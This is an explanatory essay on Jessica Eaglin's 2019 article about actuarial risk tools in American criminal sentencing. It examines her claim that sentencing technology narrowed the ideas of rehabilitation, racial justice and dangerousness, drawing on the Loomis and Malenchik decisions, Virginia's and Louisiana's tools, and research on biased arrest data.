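# Jessica Eaglin's "Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment"

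## What the article argues, and the terms it uses

In a number of American states, judges read a score before sentencing that estimates how likely the defendant is to return to the criminal justice system. The score comes from an actuarial risk tool, a statistical instrument that developers build from the records of people arrested or convicted in the past. It is often little more than a points table. In *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019), the law professor Jessica Eaglin objects to these tools because of how sentencing technology affects the ideas people use to talk about punishment, an issue most critics of the tools had not addressed.

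Eaglin argues that since the 1960s American states have adopted one technical device after another to make punishment more regular, and that these devices changed three concepts. Rehabilitation once meant reforming offenders and returning them to the community, but came to mean managing their behaviour under surveillance. Racial justice once included the effect of racial inequality on sentences, but narrowed to the uniform application of a standard. Dangerousness once meant a threat of actual harm, but merged with the likelihood of returning to the criminal justice system for any reason. In her account, these changes made today's tools easier to accept, because a reformer who already equates rehabilitation with lower risk has little reason to object to a device that measures risk. They also weakened criticism, because opponents no longer have the words to express their objection. Eaglin predicts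 that new tools will change society further, but most of the article concerns changes she believes have already happened.

Eaglin calls these devices technosocial reforms, the historian Hunter Heyck's term for deliberately rebuilding social relationships by technical means. She identifies four waves: prediction instruments in the parole systems of the 1950s and 1960s, parole guidelines in the 1970s, sentencing guidelines soon after, and today's risk tools.

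Eaglin published the article in volume 97 of the *Washington University Law Review* while she taught at Indiana University's Maurer School of Law; she has since moved to Cornell. It builds on two earlier papers. In *Against Neorehabilitation* (2013), she attacked reforms presented as rehabilitation but aimed at managing risk and cutting costs. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017), she examined the choices developers make when they build the tools: which data to collect, what counts as reoffending, which characteristics to include, and how to turn a number into a label such as "high risk". Each choice involves a judgement about accuracy, equality or the purpose of punishment, and developers were making these judgements with little guidance from the law. She proposed making developers publicly accountable for how they build the tools. By 2019 she had taken a harder position, arguing that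 better construction cannot restore a lost meaning and urging lawmakers to resist the reform altogether.

### The four purposes of punishment

American law gives four reasons for punishing: retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. In *Unpunishment Purposes*, Esser (2025) wants to revise the list but finds that courts still follow it at sentencing and when they later reconsider a sentence.

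Suppose a 23-year-old man breaks into an empty house and steals a laptop. He has two earlier convictions for theft, no job and a drug habit. A judge who sentences for retribution asks what the burglary deserves, and might settle on a year in prison, whether or not the man will steal again. A judge concerned with deterrence asks what penalty would discourage him and others from burglary, and might give two years because break-ins have become common in the town. A judge concerned with incapacitation, which means removing the opportunity to commit crime, asks how many more houses he would break into if he were free. That judge might give five years or order close electronic supervision if the expected number is high, but would have no reason to confine him if it is zero. A judge who seeks rehabilitation in the older sense aims to reform him for his own good and return him to the community, and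 so might order drug treatment and work, and leave the release date open until he is ready.

The chance that a defendant will reoffend is nearly the whole case for incapacitation but is irrelevant to retribution.

### Who decides, and when

For most of the twentieth century, the judge chose a sentence within limits that the legislature had set for the offence, and a parole board later picked the release date by looking for signs of rehabilitation. This is called indeterminate sentencing because defendants left the courtroom without knowing how long they would serve. Critics attacked it in the 1970s, as faith in rehabilitation declined. Many states then moved, some only part of the way, to determinate sentencing, in which the judge sets a finite term and the prisoner serves all of it apart from a limited credit for good behaviour.

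A parole board could observe the burglar for a year or two before deciding whether he had changed. But under a determinate sentence, any forecast used to set the term must be made at sentencing, before prison or treatment has had any effect on him.

### How a risk tool works

Developers start with records of past offenders and look for characteristics associated with reoffending. Some are static factors, which no intervention can change, such as age, gender and criminal history. Others are dynamic factors, which can change, such as drug dependency, employment, education, family ties and antisocial attitudes. Developers of more advanced tools give factors different weights, while some tools in use simply add a point for each factor present.

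Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gives one point each for being under 25, being out of work, using drugs and having an earlier conviction. The burglar scores four out of four. If the police rearrested 60 of every 100 past offenders with that score within three years, his recidivism risk is 60 per cent, and the tool may label him high risk. The calculation doesn't show whether he belongs with the 60 or the other 40.

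The figure also depends on what the developers chose to count. The most common tools at sentencing count a rearrest for any behaviour within a few years of release, so a high score reflects where the police patrol as well as what people do. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), quotes the state's corrections department as saying that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence.

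The judge usually sees the result in the presentence report, which a court officer prepares before the hearing to describe the offence and the offender. The result can affect the length of the sentence, the choice between prison and the community, and the conditions of supervision. In 2001 Virginia became the first state to build such a tool directly into judges' sentencing decisions. For certain drug and property offences, an eleven-factor worksheet sorts defendants by risk, and those at low risk are automatically recommended for an alternative to prison. A separate Virginia tool for sex offenders can raise the recommended range. Most other states give judges more freedom in how they use the score.

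Eaglin counted at least thirteen states that required risk tools at sentencing by 2017. She warned that this count probably understated use, because it covered only requirements written into statute. An earlier list by the law professor Sonja Starr, of all states that used the tools, had twenty. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court also distinguished states such as Kentucky, where judges must consider the assessment, from states such as Louisiana, where some courts may. These counts are too old to describe use in 2026. Pennsylvania was still completing its tool when Eaglin's article appeared, and she expected use to grow further after the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, endorsed the practice in 2017.

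Eaglin limits her argument to sentencing. Courts also use risk tools to decide whom to detain before trial. She sets that use aside, though she allows that some of her points may apply to it.

### Mass incarceration and the standard narrative

States adopted risk tools largely in response to "mass incarceration", a phrase that Eaglin says people use in two senses. Some mean a social and racial order in which police, courts and prisons watch and confine a large part of the population, especially black communities in cities. Others mean the costly mistake of imprisoning too many people for too long, with no gain in public safety.

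Her figures fit either description. State and federal prisons held about 196,000 people in 1970 and more than 1.6 million in 2010. In 1978 just over half of prisoners were white; by 2016 almost 60 per cent were, in her words, "black and brown". A tool that identifies low-risk defendants to keep out of prison addresses the complaint about numbers, if judges follow it. It does nothing about the racial order, and where its factors track poverty and policing, it may make that order look like a scientific finding. Much of the disagreement between Eaglin and the tools' supporters comes from their different views of what the problem is.

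Eaglin opposes what she calls the standard narrative. On this view, technology solves problems by standardising outcomes, and as it improves, people can rely on it more and more without harming people. Anyone who accepts this will judge a risk tool mainly by its accuracy, and will think a more accurate tool is better for sentencing almost by definition.

She finds the narrative first among policymakers. The developers of Ohio's tool promoted it as consistent and objective. The National Center for State Courts, which does research for state judiciaries, recommended tools as an objective way to find offenders who do not need prison. Her most persuasive example is the response to Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, who warned in 2014 against sentencing people by their education, social background or neighbourhood. He objected that such sentences would not fit the individual defendant's conduct.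 Supporters of the tools replied chiefly with studies showing that the tools predict well, which does not answer his objection.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were accurate regardless of race. Eaglin treats the dispute as more evidence of a fixation on accuracy. But although the two sides argued in terms of error rates, they were also disagreeing about which errors are unjust.

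Eaglin points to scholarly histories that trace risk tools through successive "generations", each described as better than the last. She also points to scholars who argue that because judges have always considered criminal history, a crude predictor of reoffending, a better predictor should be welcome. Eaglin replies that states once chose criminal history partly to keep other predictors out. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission based its 1980s guidelines on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, and left out factors related to poverty. By 2015 it was recommending that its new risk tool keep age, gender and county of residence.

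That is good evidence that attitudes changed, though not completely, since Eaglin herself notes in a footnote that the commission's 2019 proposal no longer included county. Some of the scholarship doesn't fit the pattern either. Starr had argued that sentencing by such scores is unconstitutional, and greater accuracy would not remove that objection. Eaglin's claim better describes which arguments influenced legislators than which arguments people made.

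### Malenchik and Loomis

Her evidence from the courts consists mainly of two decisions. One concerns Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, who pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had given him a score of 41, in the high-risk category, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which covers ten areas of life from criminal history to leisure. A second instrument indicated a probable dependence on drugs or alcohol. The judge mentioned both results and imposed six years, two of them suspended. Eaglin says this was the most the plea agreement allowed, but the opinion mentions no such limit, and the statutory ranges it sets out would have permitted seven and a half years.

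In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It held that scores may not serve as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or determine the length of a sentence. Judges may use them to supplement other evidence and to decide how a defendant serves the sentence, such as whether to suspend part of it. Malenchik had argued that a person's family troubles and economic status should never count against him. The court replied that Indiana law already required presentence reports to cover such matters, and that research "convincingly shows" that instruments drawing on them predict reoffending. The court answered an objection about fairness with a claim about prediction, and Eaglin's reading of the case is sound.

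*Loomis* fits her account less well. Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, but the plea agreement let the judge consider the dismissed charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Eaglin reports this eleven-year sentence as the maximum, but according to the opinion the maximum was seventeen and a half years. The error matters somewhat because she also cites the case as an example of a court using risk and needs to justify the longest term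 available.

Loomis claimed that the score had denied him due process because Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he could not test its accuracy, and because the score described a group rather than him and took account of his gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected each claim. It reasoned that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and that a judge who weighed the score with other factors could still reach an individualized sentence. On gender, the court said that a tool that ignored the difference between men and women would misclassify both, so including it "promotes accuracy" and benefits defendants too. This does not answer his objection to the use of gender even if the statistics were right, though he had not brought the equal protection claim that would have raised that objection most directly.

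This much supports Eaglin, but the court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. It listed the four purposes of punishment, observed that COMPAS addresses only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, and called the tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. That objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool. Eaglin's account of the case omits this passage, in which judges in 2016 still use the older vocabulary that she fears society is losing.

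The bar did little to help Loomis. The trial judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation, but he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the justices accepted this. They also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings, mostly about the tool's reliability. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, recalled that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

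### Harcourt and the "new penology"

Eaglin builds on two accounts of how prediction became so important in criminal justice. In 1992, Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon described a "new penology", in which the state gave up on reforming individuals and turned to managing groups. Writers who follow this account regret that individual cases no longer get the same attention. Bernard Harcourt, in *Against Prediction* (2007), traced statistical methods back to the 1930s and blamed nearly the opposite impulse, a long-standing wish to understand the individual criminal through science. He argued that prediction singles out certain populations, may increase crime, and changes which punishments people consider just.

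Eaglin takes a distrust of bureaucratic sorting from the first account and develops it into her idea of technical formalism, the habit of treating risk as a neutral fact and accuracy as enough to make a tool legitimate. She takes from Harcourt the claim that technical knowledge shapes ideas of justice. Harcourt anticipated that the pursuit of prediction would change society, and Eaglin says she differs from him by looking back to show that it already has.

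The contrast is less sharp than Eaglin makes it. A line she quotes from Harcourt about society's technical conception of just punishment is already in the past tense ("it chose us"). Her clearer contribution is to extend the argument from prediction to sentencing technology in general, including guidelines, and to name the particular concepts that changed. Her thesis is therefore easier to test than a general warning about prediction, because she has to show what each term meant before and after the technology arrived.

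## Rehabilitation redefined as lower risk of reoffending

For most of the first half of the twentieth century, a prisoner who wanted parole had to satisfy both a parole board and a parole agent. The board held a hearing and looked for qualities such as repentance and a willingness to accept responsibility. The agent, who would supervise him after release, had to show that the community would take him back, usually by finding him a job. In most states the agent's assurance mattered as much as the board's impression. For the agents, rehabilitation meant getting people back into work, and Eaglin draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Simon's point that the job itself then kept them in line.

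This arrangement broke down after the Second World War. Automation and frequent recessions removed many of the unskilled jobs that parolees had taken. A growing share of prisoners were black, and the association of blackness with crime made it harder to find them jobs. Social scientists advising the government had meanwhile chosen to study individual behaviour rather than the structure of the economy. Parole officials needed a reason for release that did not depend on an employer, and they found one in what Eaglin calls the clinical model. Under this model, treatment prepared a prisoner for a job he might or might not get, and the board focused on how likely he was to reoffend. By 1961 Ohio, California and Minnesota were developing prediction instruments to help distribute treatment and other services. Victor Evjen, who surveyed such instruments in 1962, cautioned that their designers had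 not meant them to identify the best time for release.

### The Salient Factor Score

Within about a decade, the federal government was using prediction for that purpose. The United States Board of Parole began a pilot project in 1972, with money from a federal agency that financed criminal justice reform. It applied the resulting guidelines across the country in 1974, and in 1976 Congress required parole officials to consider them.

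The guidelines were a table with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the prisoner's Salient Factor Score on the other. The score was an eleven-point scale built from nine items, which at first covered criminal history, drug dependence, education, employment and family status. It put each prisoner in one of four bands: very good, good, fair or poor. For each combination of seriousness and band, the table gave a range of months within which the prisoner could expect release, and the board's examiner had to explain any departure from that range.

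Suppose two men are in federal prison for the same theft. The first has no earlier convictions, finished school and held a steady job, which puts him in the "very good" band. The second has a long record, a heroin habit and no work history, which puts him in the "poor" band. With invented figures, the table might give the first man 10 to 14 months and the second 22 to 28. If the second man then spent a year learning a trade, stayed off drugs and broke no prison rules, an old-style parole board would have wanted to consider this. The table doesn't include it, so an examiner who thought he was ready for release would have to go outside the range and give reasons.

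The guidelines left rehabilitation out partly because of Peter Hoffman, who became the board's research director in 1972. In an article that year, he looked for a measure the board could use to judge how its policy was working. He found strong correlations among taking part in prison programmes, behaving well in prison and the risk of violating parole, all of which boards considered. As Eaglin reads him, he concluded that the risk figure could stand for all three, and therefore for rehabilitation. That doesn't follow, because measures that correlate across a prison population can still support different conclusions about a particular prisoner, as they do about the second man. A board that keeps only the risk figure can't identify such prisoners.

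Others welcomed the omission for different reasons. A 1975 study in the *Yale Law Journal* praised the board for abandoning the search for a "magic moment" of release, because research suggested that nobody could observe or measure rehabilitation. Eaglin also cites historians who found that officials thought the new, mostly non-white prisoners incapable of reform.

### Martinson and the rescue of rehabilitation

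In 1974 Robert Martinson reviewed studies of prison programmes and concluded that, with few exceptions, they had no appreciable effect on reoffending. His review hastened the decline of rehabilitation, which had already begun. Eaglin is more interested in how the review changed the debate. She relies on the criminologist Francis Cullen, who observed that a broad dispute about rehabilitation and the welfare state narrowed to whether programmes worked.

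Most defenders of rehabilitation accepted that it should be judged by its effect on reoffending. Researchers such as Paul Gendreau, Donald Andrews and James Bonta set out to show that the right programmes did reduce it. They also added dynamic factors, which they called needs, to the older predictors, so that an assessment could suggest treatment as well as rank prisoners by risk. In Eaglin's account, they saved rehabilitation by making the measurement of risk central to it.

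Supporters then extended the idea from prisons to sentencing. In 2010 Missouri's chief justice, William Ray Price Jr., recommended risk assessment because it would let a judge match each offender with the "cheapest and most effective rehabilitation". Another supporter, Judge Roger Warren, preferred the phrase "recidivism reduction" and conceded that "rehabilitation" did not fully describe the aim.

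### Selective incapacitation and neorehabilitation

Risk scores had already served a harsher purpose, selective incapacitation, which Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with military origins, proposed in 1982. They believed that a small number of offenders committed a disproportionate share of crime. Using a seven-factor scale to identify these offenders for long prison terms would, they argued, reduce crime without a large increase in cost. Critics replied that the scale would also select many people who would not have reoffended. In practice, the states were much less selective and imprisoned large parts of the population.

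Eaglin puts neorehabilitation on the same spectrum. Selective incapacitation uses a score to decide whom to lock up for longer, while neorehabilitation uses it to decide who can stay out of prison under supervision, which it calls rehabilitation. A neorehabilitative judge might order drug treatment and an electronic tag for the young burglar because together they reduce the chance of rearrest and cost less than prison. If the tag alone worked as well, the judge would have no reason to keep the treatment.

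Eaglin worries that such supervision spreads in practice. A low-risk defendant who would once have gone home with few conditions may now get several, and a high-risk defendant may get conditions that make it hard to keep a job. Because judges see these measures as help, they may not notice that the measures also restrain defendants.

Even if reoffending is the only measure, rehabilitation and incapacitation still differ in when they work. Incapacitation prevents crime while the sentence lasts and requires no change in the offender, whereas rehabilitation has to last after supervision ends. The results therefore depend heavily on when a study starts counting new crimes. The developers of Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders counted new felony convictions within three years of a person's return to the community, so their measure left out crimes prevented during imprisonment. The economists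 who later evaluated the tool started from the date of sentencing because they wanted to include those prevented crimes. By their measure, someone who is in prison for all three years will almost certainly count as a success. Neither measure includes whether a person has found work or recovered from addiction, which the older idea of rehabilitation valued for the person's own sake.

### The argument and two objections

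Eaglin's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Rehabilitation once meant reforming offenders for their own good and returning them to the community.
2. The people who built parole technology needed something they could measure, and they substituted the risk of reoffending.
3. After Martinson, the defenders of rehabilitation adopted the same measure, so that to rehabilitate came to mean to lower risk.
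4. Confinement and surveillance also lower risk, so officials can now present them as rehabilitation.
5. The word has kept its kindly associations.

She concludes that risk tools meet less resistance as rehabilitation than they would if their supporters called them incapacitation.

The first step of Eaglin's argument is too strong, because rehabilitation has always served public safety as well. She writes that traditional programmes tried to improve defendants' lives "for their sake alone". But by her own account, parole boards used the promise of rehabilitation to relieve overcrowding and to get prisoners into programmes. She also describes the rehabilitative purpose of punishment as reforming wrongdoers so that they will not choose crime. The offender's welfare was evidently one of several aims. Her argument can still hold, since it requires only that the other aims crowded out the offender's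 welfare. The change is then a narrowing of the concept, which is less dramatic than the change she suggests.

The second and third steps are harder to defend. Eaglin says that technology changed rehabilitation, "not because our human or political values altered". Yet she describes other causes in her own history: jobs disappeared, officials wrote off black prisoners, and faith in treatment collapsed. Officials turned to prediction after the old justification had failed. Martinson did not need a risk tool to reach his verdict either, because anyone who asks whether a programme protects the public will count reoffending. Without the Salient Factor Score, rehabilitation might still have come to mean much the same thing.

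The tools more plausibly made the new meaning last. Once the release table included risk but not progress, examiners applied that definition in every case, and the designers of later instruments inherited it. Eaglin comes close to this position when she writes that the concepts changed "through or alongside" the spread of technology. It is easy to show that they changed alongside it, but showing that they changed through it would require a comparison, perhaps between states that adopted parole prediction early and states that did not, and she does not offer one.

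### Prediction before the 1950s

Eaglin mentions Illinois, which had a parole prediction tool by the 1930s, mainly as an exception, but the tool's history matters more than that suggests. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026), the law and public policy scholars Stevenson and Cox trace statistical prediction to the 1920s and to the belief that most crime came from people with inborn defects. Parole boards then tried to separate "normals", who had given in to temptation and could reform, from prisoners they thought beyond reform. Normals might leave prison quickly, while the others could serve decades for a minor offence. Early researchers designed prediction tools to help boards rank prisoners between these extremes. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built the first tool that a parole system adopted, and Illinois used it for decades.

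Part of the change Eaglin describes therefore began a generation earlier than in her account. Parole boards were already linking statistical risk to the prospect of reform and looking for the source of crime inside the offender. Stevenson and Cox illustrate how this overlooks the person's situation. A starving person alone with somebody else's sandwich is at high risk of stealing it, but the obvious remedy is a meal. Parole agents who found people jobs were at least treating the situation as part of the problem.

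But Burgess's generation had not yet equated rehabilitation with a lower risk of reoffending. Parole boards used a score as evidence of whether a prisoner could reform, and they still saw reform as something separate from the score. The two ideas were equated in the 1970s, so Eaglin dates the change of meaning correctly. Her account of the earlier system is less accurate. That system was never as egalitarian as she implies, and its officials also used the idea of reform to justify holding people they considered hopeless. Stevenson and Cox also reverse her causal order, arguing that beliefs about criminals came first and made statistical prediction seem a natural next step.

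### What happened in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, required prisoners to serve at least 85 per cent of their sentences, and lengthened terms for violent crime. To free prison beds, it aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. It chose them with a risk tool, which it began using statewide in July 2002.

The economists Stevenson and Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). They first compared defendants who scored just above and just below the low-risk cutoff, who were alike in almost everything except the recommendation. Those just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be in custody after sentencing, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. The economists then compared how outcomes changed for eligible and ineligible defendants after the assessment was introduced. They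 found no net effect on how many people judges locked up or for how long, but judges had shifted punishment from low scorers to high scorers. New felony convictions within three years did not fall, and may have risen by about one percentage point.

Eaglin cites a February 2019 draft of this study for two claims. The first is that the tool did not reduce incarceration overall. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable reduction, and no detectable gain in public safety. The second is that the tool led judges to impose sentences 29 to 46 per cent longer on people it did not class as low risk. In the journal version's *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac give lower estimates of this gap, roughly 24 per cent on one measure and 1.75 months, against an average of 10.7 months, on another.

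Eaglin's wording is also misleading. The figure compares people on either side of the cutoff, so the gap could come from shorter sentences below it as well as longer ones above it. Comparing sentences before and after the tool was introduced is a better test of her claim. The economists estimated in 2019 that sentences rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth with the lowest.

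The judges' behaviour is awkward for Eaglin's larger thesis because it suggests that technology had done little to make them think of punishment as risk management. They followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for diversion, and they were especially ready to overlook high scores in the young. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier spells in adult custody added nine. Judges still treated defendants under 23 as less blameworthy. The tool raised this group's incarceration rate by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants; full compliance would have raised it by 15. The score may also have been of little use to judges, since a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 58 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50.

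Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders was meant for selective incapacitation and could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Yet Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that it led to much longer sentences for sexual assault but shorter ones for rape. In their earlier paper, they had suggested that a low score gives judges political cover for leniency.

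### Tools used "off-label"

*Punishing Risk* (2018), by the law professor Erin Collins, gives Eaglin firmer support. Collins compares using risk tools at sentencing to prescribing a medicine for a condition it was not approved to treat. Most of the tools come from prisons and probation departments, where staff use them after sentencing to decide how to supervise a person and which programmes to offer. According to its manual, the tool used on Anthony Malenchik in Indiana is not meant to help set the just penalty. A high score gives prison staff a reason to work on whatever is driving the person's risk, but a judge may treat it as a reason for more prison time.

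Virginia's nonviolent tool is a partial exception, as Collins acknowledges, because the state's sentencing commission designed it for sentencing. But it has little to do with rehabilitation, because the commission deliberately left out treatment needs, which it considered the responsibility of probation officers. A defendant also counted as "diverted" if sent to a local jail when the guidelines had recommended state prison, and in 2011 this was one of the most common alternatives.

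Louisiana has since gone much further in the off-label use of a tool. According to the news site Route Fifty (2025), the state's Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry (TIGER) began as a rehabilitative measure. Its score already had some influence on release by 2021, when LSU, whose researchers worked on the tool, reported that a low score had helped a man leave Angola prison after 44 years. In 2024 the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August of that year. For most people already in prison, it made a low-risk score a condition of being considered for parole.

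Seven national experts told ProPublica that no state other than Louisiana uses scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically. Applicants also need three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one. ProPublica found that the score does not reflect a prisoner's efforts to rehabilitate himself, and its designers did not intend it for individual parole decisions. The second man in the federal example could have asked an examiner to depart from the table, but in Louisiana he would not get a hearing.

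The rule was still in force in May 2026, when Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, wrote that the state had largely handed the parole board's power to an algorithm. They cite a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034. The governor's office dismisses such warnings. The forecast covers the whole rollback, so it does not show how much of the increase will come from the score alone.

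Louisiana is the clearest example of a rehabilitation tool becoming a means of confinement. It is weaker evidence for Eaglin's explanation that rehabilitation's good reputation deflects criticism. Governor Jeff Landry promoted these laws as tough on crime, and reporters readily pointed out that the score ignores whether a prisoner has changed.

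## Racial justice redefined as uniformity, and danger as recidivism risk

Soon after the federal parole board adopted its release table, states began to build similar tables for judges. Almost half the states and the federal government at some point set up a commission or legislative committee to write sentencing guidelines. Reformers wanted sentences to be more consistent. In 1973 the federal judge Marvin Frankel had attacked sentencing as lawless because so much depended on which judge a defendant got.

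Most guidelines were grids that worked like the parole table, with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the offender's record on the other. Eaglin traces both the guidelines and the parole table to the same federal funding and to some of the same people. Peter Hoffman, for example, advised the commissions in Minnesota and Washington State and became a principal drafter of the federal guidelines.

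### Why commissions chose criminal history

The offender axis of the parole table had used the Salient Factor Score, which at first included employment and education. Most sentencing commissions used criminal history alone. Eaglin gives a political reason for this. Some people wanted sentences to match what offenders deserved and others wanted them to prevent crime, but both groups could accept a criminal record as relevant, so nobody had to settle the dispute.

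Commissions were also concerned about fairness. Employment and similar factors would clearly bring race and class into the grid, and some people worried that criminal history would too. Several states later limited how long an old conviction could count.

Eaglin regards this as a time when human values still limited technology, and she has a point. The commissions left out age and employment even though their technical advisers knew that both helped to predict reoffending, which they would not have done if they had cared only about accuracy. But the limit was weaker than she suggests. The commissions excluded the predictors most obviously tied to poverty but kept criminal history, which depends heavily on policing. On Hoffman's advice, the federal commission modelled its criminal history categories more on the Salient Factor Score than on the states' provisions. Legislatures then added steep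 sentence increases for repeat offenders, most famously through "three strikes" laws.

### Racial justice as uniformity

Eaglin defines racial justice as confronting the causes and consequences of lasting racial inequality. The guidelines aimed more narrowly for judges to sentence defendants in the same cell of the sentencing grid alike, regardless of race. Eaglin draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that this aim appealed both to progressives, who expected less judicial discretion to reduce discrimination, and to conservatives, who expected it to reduce leniency.

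The young burglar has two convictions for theft. A second man of the same age commits an identical burglary. He has stolen just as often, but he lives where police rarely patrol and has no record. The grid might give the first man 12 to 18 months and the second 3 to 6 (these figures are invented). Every judge in the state would apply the same ranges, and a researcher who compared only defendants with similar records would find no disparity. But if the heavily policed areas are mostly black, black defendants will on average serve longer for the same conduct.

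Studies that praised the guidelines for reducing disparity often made this kind of comparison, treating criminal history as a legal factor unrelated to race. The law professor Albert Alschuler objected that such studies often showed only that a state had "more consistently applied its own standards". Racial disparities grew during the 1980s and 1990s in states with and without guidelines. Many guidelines also excluded or restricted mitigating circumstances, which tended to hurt minority defendants, and federal sentences for crack cocaine rose sharply.

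Eaglin models her criticism on the work of Derrick Bell, a legal scholar who argued that formal equality could preserve racial inequality. A rule that the law must treat everyone alike ignores history and present circumstances, and it can reassure people that discrimination is over. Eaglin thinks uniform sentencing had a similar effect. Once researchers announced that the guidelines worked, people could easily conclude that any remaining racial gap came from the defendants themselves.

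She calls this reification, which means treating something people have made as if it were a natural fact. A criminal record depends on what legislators make a crime, where police patrol and whom prosecutors charge, but on the grid it looks like a fact about the offender. The historian Elizabeth Hinton, another of her main sources, found that from the 1960s the federal government directed spending on police and criminal justice at poor urban neighbourhoods. This helps explain why so many of the people arrested were not white.

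Eaglin also argues that the guidelines encouraged technical formalism. Officials who judge a tool by its accuracy will respond to evidence of racial disparity by adjusting the tool. They are less likely to ask whether the state should punish people for the things the tool counts.

Eaglin's description of the guidelines is more convincing than her claim that they narrowed the idea of racial justice. She offers little evidence of how people used the term beforehand, and some of her sources suggest that its meaning had already narrowed. She cites works from 1969 and 1971 to show that policymakers in the 1970s saw the arbitrary decision-maker as the problem, but those works predate even the parole table. People who already saw the problem that way would naturally want a grid. The broader idea also didn't disappear after the guidelines. In 1988, the law professor Charles Ogletree was urging reforms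 aimed at structural problems.

The two leading court decisions on risk tools also pose a difficulty for Eaglin's argument, because they come from Indiana and Wisconsin, which are not on her list of states with sentencing guidelines. Earlier guidelines or the federal example may have influenced judges there, but she does not show that they did. Her later essay, *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame*, describes race and technology as shaping each other. That view fits the history better than an account in which technology comes first.

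### What a rearrest figure measures

Today's risk tools extend the same problem. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods, and 400 in each commit another crime. Police arrest a quarter of those who reoffend in the lightly policed neighbourhood (100 people) and half in the heavily policed one (200 people). Recorded recidivism is therefore 10 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second, although the true rate in both is 40 per cent.

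| Neighbourhood (invented figures) | People released | Reoffend | Share of reoffenders arrested | Measured recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly policed | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 25% | 10% |
| Heavily policed | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 50% | 20% |

A developer who builds a tool from these records will find that anything more common in the heavily policed neighbourhood, such as unemployment or earlier arrests, appears to predict reoffending. Testing the tool on new cases will not reveal the mistake, because as long as policing stays the same, officers will again arrest 20 per cent of the people released there, and the tool will look accurate. It does predict arrests accurately, but a judge would be wrong to conclude from it that people from that neighbourhood are twice as likely to commit crimes.

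Different facts could produce the same records. Suppose that 200 people reoffended in one neighbourhood and 400 in the other, and that police arrested half in each. Measured recidivism would again be 10 and 20 per cent. The law professor Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), insists on separating these possibilities because they call for different remedies. If policing has distorted the figures, developers should predict something else or stop predicting. If offending really differs, changing the tool would only hide the difference, and the state has to decide how to respond to it. Mayson adds that such a difference would reflect poverty and segregation, and would not be evidence of anyone's innate character.

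Both possibilities occur in practice. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested black people for it far more often. For murder and robbery, the black arrest rate in 2017 was about seven times the white rate. Mayson takes no position on how much differences in arrests for violence reflect differences in offending. The records often cannot show which possibility applies. In the national figures she cites, police cleared 45.6 per cent of violent offences and 17.6 per cent of property offences by arrest.

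Eaglin should distinguish more clearly between figures distorted by policing and real differences in offending, although her point about reification applies to both. Distorted figures make the score wrong about who offends. If offending does differ, the score may be right, but it presents the effects of deprivation as a trait of the defendant.

The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS did not resolve this question. It concerned conflicting measures of fairness, which Mayson illustrates with two groups of ten people. In the first group, police rearrest three people and the tool flags four, two of them correctly. In the second, police rearrest two and the tool flags two, one of them correctly. Half the flags in each group are correct, which is the kind of accuracy Northpointe claimed. But the tool wrongly flags two of the seven people in the first group who are not rearrested,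 and only one of the eight in the second. ProPublica objected to this kind of gap. When rearrest rates differ, a tool generally cannot satisfy both standards. Both sides also relied on official records to decide who had reoffended, so their error rates could not show whether the records were skewed. Eaglin is right that an argument about accuracy can leave out that question.

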